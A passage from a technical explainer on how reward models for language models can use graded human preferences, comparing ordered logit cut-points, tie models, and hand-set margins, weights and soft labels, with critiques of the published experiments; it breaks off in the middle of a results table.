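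With free cut-points, the order in which a dataset stores the two responses in each pair also matters. Many preference datasets list the chosen response first, so every answer is a tie or better, and free cut-points can reproduce the overall share of each grade with every gap at zero. The cut-points absorb the fact that people preferred these responses, leaving only differences in degree to inform the scores. The lower cut-points can also fall indefinitely, because there are no answers below them. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) contains a similar result for home advantage. If one group of competitors always plays at home against another group and always wins, the likelihood is highest when the home advantage is infinite. Symmetric cut-points avoid the problem because reversing a pair together with its grade leaves the loss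 unchanged.

In Afsharrad and colleagues' tests the symmetric version often did better, which fits this reasoning.

### When the best fit lies at infinity

A gap of 1 lies inside the band for "slightly better", from 0.5 to 2, but the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.35. Doubling the gap and all the cut-points raises the probability to 0.61, and multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 0.99. The noise stays the same size, so it matters less as the gap and cut-points grow.

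Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap in the training data lies inside the band for its answer, stretching the scores and cut-points always lowers the loss, which approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite set of them is best. A large reward model trained on one label per pair can come close to this. In a run on HelpSteer3, the model put about 85% of training pairs in the correct band, and without a penalty, the cut-points were still growing when training ended. This growth is expected from the theorem, although a limited run doesn't prove that no finite optimum exists.

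Parameter estimates can diverge to infinity even without perfect classification. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the exact condition for models in which the scores are linear in the parameters. Each observed answer requires the noise to fall within certain limits. A finite maximum exists exactly when every parameter change that widens these limits for one answer narrows them for another. Otherwise, the likelihood can always be improved. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, can check this condition. For a reward model whose final layer is linear, a developer could run the check on that layer while holding the rest of the network fixed.

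If people call response C "much better" in every comparison that includes it, raising C's score makes all those answers more probable and doesn't affect any others, so C's best score is infinite. This is true even if people disagree enough about the other responses for all their best scores to be finite. In that case, C's best score would also be finite if just one person called C only slightly better than another response.

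### Does a penalty on the cut-points also bound the scores?

Afsharrad and colleagues add a multiple of the sum of the squared cut-points to the loss. They state that this guarantees a finite optimum and also anchors the scores, because the loss links the scores to the cut-points.

The penalty stops scores and cut-points from growing together, but it doesn't limit every score. It also limits the gap for pairs with middle grades, because "slightly better" pulls the gap towards a point between two finite cut-points. But a pair in the top grade has a cut-point on one side only. Its loss is −log σ(s − c), where s is the gap and c is the highest cut-point, and this keeps falling as s grows, whatever the value of c. If the dataset is one pair with the answer "much better", for example, nothing limits the gap. The same is true of response C, because raising its score doesn't move any cut-point and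 so doesn't increase the penalty.

In their experiments, the scores leveled off once the penalty was in place. During training, the chosen responses settled at scores of about 0 to 2 and the rejected ones at about −2 to −4. Conflicting labels could produce this, and so could the shared network, since raising the score of one response also raises the scores of similar responses. Scores that were still growing slowly could also look level. When the gap is d beyond the top cut-point, the gradient on it is roughly e^(−d). At a constant learning rate, a gap free to grow would take about 150 times as many steps to get 10 units past the cut-point as to get 5 units past it. The reward model's learning rate also fell during training. A flat curve at the end is therefore weak evidence that the optimum is finite.

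A penalty on the scores would keep them from growing without limit. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* uses one in a model with ties, penalizing the competitors' strengths but not the tie threshold. With the top cut-point at 2, adding even 0.01s² to the loss of a "much better" pair, where s is the gap between its two scores, would stop the gap at about 4.35. As long as people use every grade at least once, bounding the scores also bounds the cut-points, because moving a cut-point too far in either direction makes some of the observed answers very improbable.

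Afsharrad and colleagues tried weight decay, a penalty on the network's weights that indirectly limits scores, and saw no improvement. But they used ranking accuracy to choose which saved models to keep, and an oversized score gap in the right direction affects calibration without changing the ranking. Shrinking the cut-points too far also affects calibration, because the noise has a fixed size. With cut-points at ±0.5, the model gives two equally good responses a 24% chance of a tie. If the penalty halves those cut-points, the chance falls to 12%, and no change in the scores can raise it.

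### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a loss that treats a graded answer as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each cut-point: is the gap above this boundary or below it? "Slightly better" means above the three lower cut-points and below the highest. For an answer of grade k, the all-threshold loss is

L = Σ_(l<k) −log σ(s − c_l) + Σ_(l≥k) −log σ(c_l − s)

At a gap of 1, the all-threshold loss for "slightly better" is 1.04, which happens to match the ordered logit loss to two decimals. "Much worse" is on the wrong side of three cut-points, and its loss is 6.04, compared with 3.05 under the ordered logit, so the all-threshold loss penalizes distant misses more heavily. It also moves the gap that best fits a single "slightly better" from 1.25 to about 1.57, because the three lower cut-points push the gap up and only one pushes it down.

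The five losses don't correspond to a probability distribution, because their e^(−L) values sum to 0.75, not 1. Each term is still the correct log-probability for its yes-or-no question under the ordered logit model. If that model is right, minimising the all-threshold loss leads to the same scores and cut-points given enough data, and the usual formula then turns them into probabilities.

Rennie and Srebro's *Loss Functions for Preference Levels* compares this all-threshold loss with an immediate-threshold version, which uses only the two cut-points at the ends of the correct band. The all-threshold loss gave the lowest errors on MovieLens film ratings. It also has the theoretical advantage of setting an upper limit on how many grades a prediction is off by.

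Afsharrad and colleagues dropped the immediate-threshold loss because of those results. But the factored form of p_k shows that, for a middle grade, the ordered logit loss equals the immediate-threshold loss plus a width term, −log(1 − e^(−w)). With the cut-points held fixed, the two losses therefore have the same gradient with respect to the scores. Poor results for one are some evidence against the other, unless the width term improves performance by keeping the bands apart. In Afsharrad and colleagues' own experiments, the ordered logit with symmetric cut-points generally did better than the all-threshold loss.

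The indexing of the all-threshold loss in their paper is inconsistent with their probability formula, which matters to anyone implementing the loss. They number the grades from −K to K, with 0 for a tie, and leave out a cut-point numbered 0. Their probability formula places grade 1 between cut-points 1 and 2, but their all-threshold formula pushes the gap for grade 1 below cut-point 1, where ties belong. As printed, the all-threshold formula gives "slightly better" and "tie" the same loss and leaves no grade above the highest cut-point. This may only be a slip in notation, but if the training code followed the printed formula, the all-threshold results come from a model that couldn't distinguish a slight preference from a tie. Numbering the grades from 1 upwards, as in the formula above, avoids the problem.

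### Two older models of ties

Statisticians extended Bradley–Terry to ties well before anyone trained reward models. Rao and Kupper argued in 1967 that judges whose perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference will report none. Write π for a response's strength, which is e raised to its score. Their model is

P(first preferred) = π₁ / (π₁ + λπ₂)

with λ at least 1. Dividing through by π₁ turns this into σ(s − ln λ), so it is the ordered logit model with three grades and cut-points at ±ln λ. When λ is 1, ties disappear and Bradley–Terry remains. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) keeps λ in range during fitting by writing it as 1 + e^α, much as exponentials keep a longer list of cut-points in order.

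Davidson's model, from 1970, has a different form. The probabilities of first, tie and second are in the proportions

e^(s/2) : 2ν : e^(−s/2)

where ν controls how common ties are. Whatever its value, the odds of first against second are e^s. This was Davidson's aim. He wanted the possibility of a tie to leave the odds between the two responses unchanged, and Rao and Kupper's model doesn't have that property. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's version as gated. One part of the model determines whether there is a winner, and given that there is one, a plain Bradley–Terry choice determines which.

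The difference matters to a developer who discards ties. For example, we can use a gap of 1 and set λ = 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time.

| | First | Tie | Second | Gap estimated after discarding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 1.47 |
| Davidson | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Dropping the ties and fitting Bradley–Terry to the remaining answers wastes data but recovers the correct gap if Davidson's model is right. The same procedure overestimates the gap by almost 50% if Rao and Kupper's model is right.

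Chen and colleagues assumed these values of λ and ν rather than estimating them, and used them to train translation and summarisation models. For translation, their tied pairs were the two versions of a sentence that an automatic metric scored most nearly equal. Output quality fell when ordinary DPO treated those pairs as wins, but not when either tie model treated them as ties. The ties did not come from people, so the experiment can't show which model describes human judges better.

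*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies both models to rankings of chatbots. Earlier work counted a tie as half a win for each side. Zhao and colleagues used Davidson's model to handle ties in their comparisons of Chinese paintings. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.995 with one from Elo, the chess rating system, when both methods used the same expert ratings as fixed points. The way a model handles ties seems to have little effect on rankings, but it has a larger effect on predicted tie rates and the size of the gaps.

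### Other accounts of how people choose a grade

The ordered logit model assumes that a person perceives the gap between two items once and reports the grade whose band contains it. Agresti also fitted a model of the odds between neighbouring grades, log(p_k / p_(k+1)) = c_k − s. With three grades, this is Davidson's model with the scores halved. On the typewriter ribbon data, the seven-grade versions of the ordered logit and the neighbouring-grade model fitted about equally well, and 300 comparisons were too few to tell them apart. Agresti's measure of misfit was 48.2 for the neighbouring-grade model and 49.8 for the ordered logit, each with 53 degrees of freedom, and a correct model would score around 53.

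Sequential models describe a different process, in which a person climbs the scale. Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2012), in *A Sequential Decision Approach to Ordinal Preferences in Recommender Systems*, suppose that someone rating a film first asks whether it deserves more than one star. If it doesn't, the rating is one star. If it does, they ask whether it deserves more than two, and so on. Each question comes with its own noise, so the probability of stopping at grade k is

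p_k = F_k × (1 − F_1) × (1 − F_2) × … × (1 − F_(k−1))

With the cut-points used earlier and a score of 1, the top grade has a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.27 in the ordered logit. The person has to pass four separate tests to reach it, and may stop at any of them. Tran and colleagues argue that this is more flexible, because each step can involve different criteria. A viewer might withhold one star for bad acting and the fifth for lack of originality.

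On about a million MovieLens ratings, the sequential model with logistic noise gave the actual ratings a geometric mean probability about 2% higher than the cumulative model did. The full version also used information from related films and users that the cumulative model lacked. The cumulative model had the smaller average error, 0.693 stars against 0.703. These differences are too small to settle how people choose a rating. With Gompertz noise, the two models give identical probabilities, so ratings alone couldn't distinguish them.

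Climbing describes star ratings naturally but suits comparisons less well, because the result depends on which end of the scale people start from. With symmetric cut-points and two equally good responses (a gap of zero), climbing from the bottom gives "much worse" a probability of 0.12 and "much better" only 0.02. Adjusting the cut-points can fix this at a gap of zero but not at every gap. People comparing two responses might more plausibly decide first whether they differ, then which is better, and finally by how much. Davidson's model includes the first two steps.

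## What do margins, weights and soft labels assume about the same answers?

An ordered logit model estimates the boundaries between grades from the answers. Most language model developers instead keep the binary loss, −log σ(s), and either discard the grades or use them to adjust the loss by amounts they pick by hand. Lambert describes reducing grades to a chosen and a rejected response as the most common practice, and notes that using the size of a preference has not become standard.

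### One "slightly better" pair under four methods

In what follows, s is the gap in favour of the response the annotator preferred.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, subtracted a margin m from the gap before computing the loss:

L = −log σ(s − m)

One version of the margin loss set the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The loss has the same form as the ordered logit loss for the top grade, with the margin in place of the highest cut-point. So under the margin loss, "slightly better" means "better by at least 1", with no upper limit.

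Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the data grew. Annotators still chose among four grades, but the team trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better" and merged these into a single binary label. It discarded pairs with similar responses, so "slightly better" pairs had no effect on the reward model.

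For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues multiplied the binary loss by a weight w of 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better":

L = −w log σ(s)

A "slightly better" pair keeps its ordinary binary loss but has a third of the influence of a "much better" pair. Wang and colleagues compare this weighting to showing the model the stronger pairs more often.

Apple used soft labels for the models it described in 2024. A soft label replaces the certainty of a binary label with a target probability p:

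L = −p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log σ(−s)

The targets were 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". The loss is lowest when σ(s) equals the target p, so the best gaps s for these grades are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, respectively.

The next table gives the pull of one "slightly better" answer on the gap. As before, a positive pull widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

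| Method | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Discarded (Llama 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin of 1 (Llama 2) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Weight of 1 (HelpSteer2) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Soft label of 0.75 (Apple) | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.13 | −0.23 |

Of the three methods, only the soft label can narrow the gap. With a margin, "slightly better" widens the gap more strongly than a binary label does, which is odd for an answer that reports a small difference. The soft label narrows the gap with a strength of at most 0.25, whereas the ordered logit model in the previous section did so with a strength of 0.85 at a gap of 4.

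### What happens to the predicted probabilities

Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses, and 73 call the first "slightly better" while 27 call it "slightly worse". For a second pair, 60 call the first response "slightly better" and 40 call it "much worse". Margins, weights and soft labels each lead to a different prediction of how many people would choose the first response.

| Method | 73 "slightly better", 27 "slightly worse" | 60 "slightly better", 40 "much worse" |
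|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 73% | 60% |
| Discarding slight preferences | no data | falls towards 0% |
| Margin | 84% | 60% |
| Weight | 73% | 33% |
| Soft label | 62% | 47% |

On the first pair, the margin makes the model overconfident and the soft label makes it underconfident. If the same 100 people had all expressed strong preferences, still split 73 to 27, a margin of 3 would have raised the prediction to 97%. This fits Touvron and colleagues' observation that the margin helped when the responses clearly differed but pushed scores towards the extremes.

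On the second pair, weights and soft labels both rank the second response higher, although most people preferred the first. A developer may want this if 40 people's strong dislike should matter more than 60 people's mild approval. But then σ(s) is no longer the chance that a person chooses the first response, and a developer who treats it as that chance will make poor predictions.

Discarding slight preferences also distorts the estimated gap when people disagree less sharply. In the ordered logit example with cut-points at ±0.5 and ±2 and a gap of 1, 73% of people would choose the first response if they had to pick one. If only the "much better" and "much worse" answers are kept, 85% of them favour the first response.

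Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of the hand-set methods is based on a model of how people choose a grade. They also object that developers have no principled way to set the numbers and must set them again whenever the list of grades changes.

Training cannot learn useful margins, weights or soft targets by minimising the losses that contain them. Smaller margins and weights always reduce the loss, so if training could adjust them, it would lower the margins without limit and shrink the weights to zero. It would also move the soft target for a grade to 1 whenever the average gap for that grade was positive. On ordinary data, cut-points in an ordered logit model don't move to such extremes, because answers in neighbouring grades push them in opposite directions. Developers can still compare a few settings on held-out data, but with four grades there are many combinations to try.

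### What developers report

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same data with three of the losses and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that each pair a better response with a worse one. The models trained with the binary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7. The weighted-loss model did better than the binary-loss model on difficult chat tasks (83.5 against 80.3) and on safety (93.2 against 90.5), but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

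Starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, they got 92.7 with the binary loss, 93.0 with the margin and 93.7 with the weights. They also tried all three in direct preference optimisation. The resulting language models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of chat ability, with uncertainty of about three points either way. So the weights gave a small advantage in ranking pairs, but hardly any on Arena Hard.

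Other results conflict. Apple reports that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels did not help a reward model separate similar responses, while a margin helped slightly. But that study estimated the strength of each preference from the votes of several reward models, so its soft labels did not come from people's grades. These comparisons mostly measure accuracy, not calibration.

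The weights, the margins and the original soft targets all date from 2023 and 2024. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a preference loss similar to the 2024 one. For mathematics, Apple replaced the reward model with rule-based checks of the answers, but it still used a reward model for text-only and image prompts.

Both generations of Apple's reward model also learned from grades of single responses. In 2024 these grades covered instruction following, length, truthfulness and harmlessness, each with three possible values. Such grades show how good a response is in absolute terms, which comparisons do not. However, Apple predicted the grades with separate output layers, to improve the network's internal representation of a response. The preference score was still learned only from comparisons, so its zero point remained arbitrary.

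### A defence of soft labels

The strongest case for soft labels comes from Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They give the target a definite meaning. For each pair of responses, some share of the population prefers the first. Liu and colleagues call this share the oracle value, and treat an annotator as a random member of the population. Their single assumption, marginal unbiasedness, is that the numbers standing for the annotators' answers average out to the oracle value:

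E[Z] = P(first preferred)

Z is the number for one answer, for example 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". If 80% of people prefer the first response, the average Z must be 0.8. With binary labels, the average is 0.8 when 80% of annotators answer 1. With three grades, it is 0.8 if 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 0.5, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist for any oracle value (0.8 here) between the lowest and highest label, whatever the labels in between.

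Under this assumption, finer labels don't change what the model learns from unlimited data. The soft-label loss can be rewritten as

L = log(1 + e^s) − Zs

Z appears only once in the loss, multiplied by s, so averaging the loss over many annotators replaces Z with its mean. Three-grade and binary labels have the same mean and therefore the same expected loss for every reward model. This loss is lowest at σ(s) = 0.8.

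The labels do differ in how much they scatter around the mean. In the example, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, for a binary label and 0.06 for the three-grade label. With five grades at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, annotators could answer 0.75 in 80% of cases and 1 in the other 20%, which would give a variance of 0.01. The pull on the gap from one label is Z − σ(s), so graded labels give training the same average pull with less noise.

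One can also see a binary label as a finer label with noise added. If a fair coin toss turns each 0.5 in the three-grade answers into 0 or 1, the 60% who answered 1 stay as they are and half of the 40% who answered 0.5 join them, which makes 80%. The coin tosses contain no information about the responses.

### What the theorem promises

Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit noise. The definition attaches a random plus or minus sign to each training example and looks for the model whose losses line up best with the signs. The average strength of that match, over many random draws, is the complexity. A standard result then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

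expected loss ≤ training loss + 2 × complexity + √(log(1/δ)/n)

where n is the number of training examples. The theorem states that unbiased graded labels never have a higher complexity than unbiased binary labels. The proof rests on the fact that the best match to the signs is a convex function of the labels, so extra noise in the labels can only raise it on average. The same argument covers direct preference optimisation.

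The theorem guarantees a smaller upper bound on the loss but doesn't establish how much smaller. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss in any particular training run. The guarantee also doesn't cover the share of pairs put in the right order.

Unbiased grades are guaranteed to be at least as good as binary labels, but five grades are not guaranteed to be better than three. Suppose people are evenly divided over a pair. If all annotators on a three-grade form answer "same", their labels are unbiased and have zero variance. If annotators on a five-grade form answer 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half, their labels are also unbiased, but the variance is 0.0625.

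All of this depends on the labels being unbiased. If the average label for a pair is 0.7 when the true share is 0.8, more data will bring the model's prediction closer to 0.7 rather than 0.8.

### Two experiments with simulated labels

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues needed the same pairs labelled at different levels of detail. They started from a public set of about 77,000 preference pairs with only binary labels. A large reward model trained on those pairs gave a score gap for each one. They divided the gaps by 20/3, converted them to probabilities and used these as the oracle values.

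The large model was nearly certain about most pairs, whereas human datasets contain many slight preferences, so Liu and colleagues chose a divisor that made probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7 the most common. For example, the division lowered the probability for a gap of 4 from 98% to 65%.

They then drew labels at random from the oracle values. For the graded labels, they used five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1) and chose between the two on either side of the oracle value, with probabilities that made the average equal the oracle value. They trained two small language models, with about 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, on each set of labels in five separate runs. They tested the models on 1,024 pairs from the same source and on RewardBench for unfamiliar data.

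| Labels | Llama, same source | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same source | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Oracle values | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Graded labels barely changed accuracy on familiar data but raised it by about 3.5 points on RewardBench. That gain was far larger than the variation between runs for Llama and well above it for Gemma. Nearly all the gain came from going from two levels to three.

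The way the labels were drawn probably accounts for much of this. For a pair with an oracle value of 0.65, the random binary label favours the lower-scoring response 35% of the time. The three-level label is 0.5 or 1 and the five-level label is 0.5 or 0.8, so neither ever favours the lower-scoring response. In effect, the experiment compared binary labels that were often reversed with graded labels that never were. But Zhang and colleagues found that human annotators who use grades often disagree about which response is better.

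The experiment's binary labels contained artificial reversals that weren't in the dataset's original labels, so the result doesn't show that converting an existing binary dataset to grades would help.

The gain also depended on the loss. Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the gap is wide enough. RewardBench accuracy was 75.8% with binary labels, 76.2% with three levels and 76.6% with five, and these differences are within the variation between runs.

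In a second experiment, they fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Making a quarter or half of the training pairs ties raised accuracy by one to two points on pairs from the same source. Results on RewardBench followed no consistent pattern. Llama scored 76.6% with no ties, 76.7% with a quarter, 75.5% with half and 77.5% with three quarters. Gemma rose from 83.2% with no ties to 84.9% with a quarter, then fell to 82.8% with half and 82.4% with three quarters. When every training pair was a tie, both models did worse than guessing, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

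The ties had a clearer effect on the size of the gaps. Without ties, Gemma had an average loss of 6.48 on the test pairs despite an accuracy of 93.6%, so it must have been extremely confident in some of its mistakes. With 25% ties, the loss was 0.60. In the run without ties, every label favoured the higher-scoring response outright, so nothing in the data limited the gaps. This is good evidence that including ties reduces overconfidence, but not that using soft labels for them works better than using a tie model.

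### Does "slightly better" mean that 75% of people would agree?

Liu and colleagues call their assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907. Visitors guessed the weight of an ox, and the average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, one pound short of the true weight. But everyone in that contest was estimating the same quantity. Someone who calls a response "slightly better" is normally reporting how large the difference seems to them, not estimating how many others would agree.

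Binary labels are unbiased without such an estimate if annotators are a random sample and each picks the response they prefer, because the expected share of 1s is then the population share by definition. With grades, Liu and colleagues' assumption places a strong condition on how people answer, although they say it is no stricter than the usual binary one.

Suppose a form has no tie option, and let A, B, C and D be the shares of people who answer "much better", "slightly better", "slightly worse" and "much worse". The share who prefer the first response is A + B. If the labels are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, their average is A + 0.75B + 0.25C, which equals A + B only if B = C. So if people report their own preferences, the average label matches that share on every pair only if "slightly better" and "slightly worse" are equally common on each pair.

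That is implausible for many pairs. In the photosynthesis example, suppose 96 of 100 people call the response with the better layout "slightly better" and 4 call it "slightly worse". The average label is 0.73, but the share who prefer it is 0.96. A soft label of 0.75 cannot represent both the small difference and the near-unanimous agreement about it.

Liu and colleagues propose to solve this by telling annotators in the guidelines that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. The answers would then have a definite numerical meaning, but annotators would be estimating how many people prefer a response instead of judging how much better it is. For the photosynthesis pair, an annotator who expected 96% agreement would have to answer "much better", even if they saw only a small difference. On a pair that divides people 60 to 40, someone with a strong preference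 would have to answer "same" or "slightly better". Liu and colleagues did not test the guideline on people.

The simulated annotators also knew the population unusually well. In the earlier example with an oracle value of 0.8, a five-grade label has a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.16, so it is worth 16 binary labels. Under the ordered logit model, each person's perception of the gap is noisy, so even a label on an infinitely fine scale would be worth only about two binary labels on that pair.

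Existing data can't easily settle what annotators mean. HelpSteer2's filtering ensures that in every "slightly better" pair with three retained annotations, all three favour the same response. This doesn't establish that more than 75% of annotators agreed, because when five people judge a pair on a form without ties, at least three must favour the same side. Keeping the three most similar answers can therefore produce unanimity where there was little agreement.

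In a model of one user, a target of 0.75 most naturally means that the user would choose the same response three times out of four. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices less often than Apple's targets of 0.75 and 0.95 imply.

Soft labels can be useful even when unbiasedness fails. Suppose that people answer as the ordered logit model says, with cut-points at ±0.5 and ±2, and that the five labels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. True gaps of 1, 2 and 3 then lead to fitted gaps of 0.69, 1.42 and 2.25. The fitted model is underconfident, but it keeps the gaps in the right order because a larger gap always raises the average label. At a gap of 1, the average soft label also retains about 96% of the information in the full set of grades, so it loses very little precision. This may explain why a method with a doubtful assumption performs well on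 tests of ranking.

### Is a tie model worth the trouble?

Liu and colleagues argue against models that give ties their own probability, such as Rao and Kupper's. They say a reward model only has to guide a language model's training, so it needs to capture the general direction of people's preferences and not the exact chance of a tie. In their view, predicting a draw makes sense in football because a draw there has consequences. Rao and Kupper's model also adds a parameter to tune and handles only three grades. Liu and colleagues expect that a five-grade version would need two more parameters, which would be slow and difficult to tune together.

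Afsharrad and colleagues' ordered logit model addresses the practical part of this argument because training learns the cut-points along with the scores, so nobody has to search for them. Symmetric cut-points also need only two numbers for five grades, one fewer than Liu and colleagues expected. Learning them still requires some tuning, since Afsharrad and colleagues had to choose a penalty and a separate learning rate. But soft labels also have settings to choose. Liu and colleagues use 0.75 for "slightly better" in their proposed guideline and 0.8 in their experiments.

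The argument about purpose is stronger. If a developer wants only to rank responses, the extra probabilities may not be worth the trouble. But using the same targets for everyone is a problem when predicting for individual users. Suppose two users perceive the same difference between two responses, but one calls it "slightly better" and the other "significantly better". Apple's targets would pull the score gap towards 1.10 for the first user and 2.94 for the second. A model that fits scores for each user would represent the second user as caring far more about the difference, when the two may only use the words differently.

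## Do learned cut-points give better reward models?

A reward model can improve in three ways. It can rank more pairs of responses correctly, better predict whether people will say "slightly better" or "much better", or produce a better language model when used in training. One improvement doesn't guarantee another. For example, a model that scored every good response just above every bad one would rank them perfectly, but its scores wouldn't predict how strongly people preferred the good response.

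Afsharrad and colleagues ran the main experiments on cut-points learned from human grades, measuring ranking accuracy and how well the models predicted preference strength. They also proposed a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) with learned cut-points, but left testing it to future work.

### Six losses in twelve settings

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr), using the grades in HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3. For each pair of base model and dataset, they compared six losses: the ordered logit with symmetric cut-points, the ordered logit with free cut-points, the all-threshold loss, and the three losses that use hand-set margins, weights or soft labels. They tested every model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which has subtler errors and deliberate differences in style. The table gives overall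 accuracy in per cent.

| Data and base model | RewardBench, symmetric cut-points | RewardBench, best other loss | RM-Bench, symmetric cut-points | RM-Bench, best other loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3 | 82.0 (all-threshold) | 65.1 | 65.8 (all-threshold) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 (weights) | 64.7 | 63.0 (weights) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft labels) | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft labels) |
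| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft labels) | 67.6 | 67.3 (weights) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 (weights) | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 (weights) | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) |

Symmetric cut-points come first in 7 of the 12 settings. They lose in three of the four Mistral settings, and for Zephyr on HelpSteer2 they tie with the margin loss for last place on RewardBench.

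Averaged over all 12 settings, symmetric cut-points score 71.1, weights 69.4, margins 69.1, the all-threshold loss 68.0, free cut-points 67.6 and soft labels 66.8. So a developer who had to pick one loss in advance would have done best with symmetric cut-points, by 1.7 points. Picking the right hand-set loss would have been difficult, because weights did best of the three in five settings, margins in four and soft labels in three.

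All six losses use the grades in some way, so these results can't show whether using grades is better than ignoring them. The tuning was also uneven, since Afsharrad and colleagues list a search over the penalty on the cut-points, with different values for different models and datasets, but no search over the margins, weights or soft targets. The differences between losses on RM-Bench come mostly from chat and safety, because every loss stayed below 60% on mathematics and code, where guessing gets 50%.

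Making the cut-points symmetric mattered more than choosing between cut-points and weights. The ordered logit did better with symmetric cut-points than with free ones in 10 of the 12 settings, by 3.5 points on average. With free cut-points, it did worse on average than margins or weights. The all-threshold models also had free cut-points, so the free ordered logit is a fairer comparison for them than the symmetric one. The all-threshold loss did better than the free ordered logit in all six HelpSteer2 settings but worse in all six HelpSteer3 settings. It may therefore have done poorly against the symmetric model more because its cut-points were free than because of the loss itself.

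### Shifting the labels by one level

To see how label errors affect training, Afsharrad and colleagues altered a share of the HelpSteer2 labels and retrained the symmetric Llama model. In one version, they moved each selected label up or down one level with equal probability. In the other, they replaced each one with a random grade.

| Share of labels altered | Shifted, RewardBench | Shifted, RM-Bench | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench |
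|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Shifting the labels did little harm, even when every label was shifted. Predictions of preference strength on unaltered validation labels hardly changed either. Afsharrad and colleagues call this "systematic shift noise" and say the cut-points absorbed the annotators' biases. But the direction of each shift was random, so there was no consistent bias to absorb. The shifts also never reversed a preference, since "slightly better" became either a tie or "better", and both benchmarks measure only which response scores higher.

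An annotator who regularly says "much better" where others say "better" would show a real difference in scale use. Shared cut-points could move to compensate if all annotators used "much better" this freely, but no single set would fit everyone if only some did. The noise test doesn't cover that second case.

The test is more useful as a guide to how much results vary by chance. As the share of shifted labels rose from none to all, the RewardBench reasoning score went from 80.4 to 77.1, 76.4, 72.6 and then 88.1. Shifting every label is unlikely to have improved reasoning by almost 8 points. Even the unaltered model's RM-Bench results differ from those in the main experiment (41.8% instead of 48.7% on the hardest pairs), presumably because they come from a different run or saved version. Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed throughout. Nine of the twelve differences in the first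 table are 2.1 points or less, so the 7 wins are weak evidence, and the average advantage of symmetric cut-points could shrink or grow with more runs.

### Predicting "slightly" and "much"

Cut-points are meant to predict grades, which ranking benchmarks don't test. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore tested whether the Llama model could predict the grades of 448 HelpSteer2 pairs on a seven-level scale from "much worse" to "much better". For comparison, they froze the scores of models trained with margins, weights and soft labels, then fitted cut-points to those scores.

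The last row of the table is a baseline that always answers "tie". It isn't in their paper, and its figures are estimates based on the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2.

| Method | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-points learned with the scores | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Margin, cut-points fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
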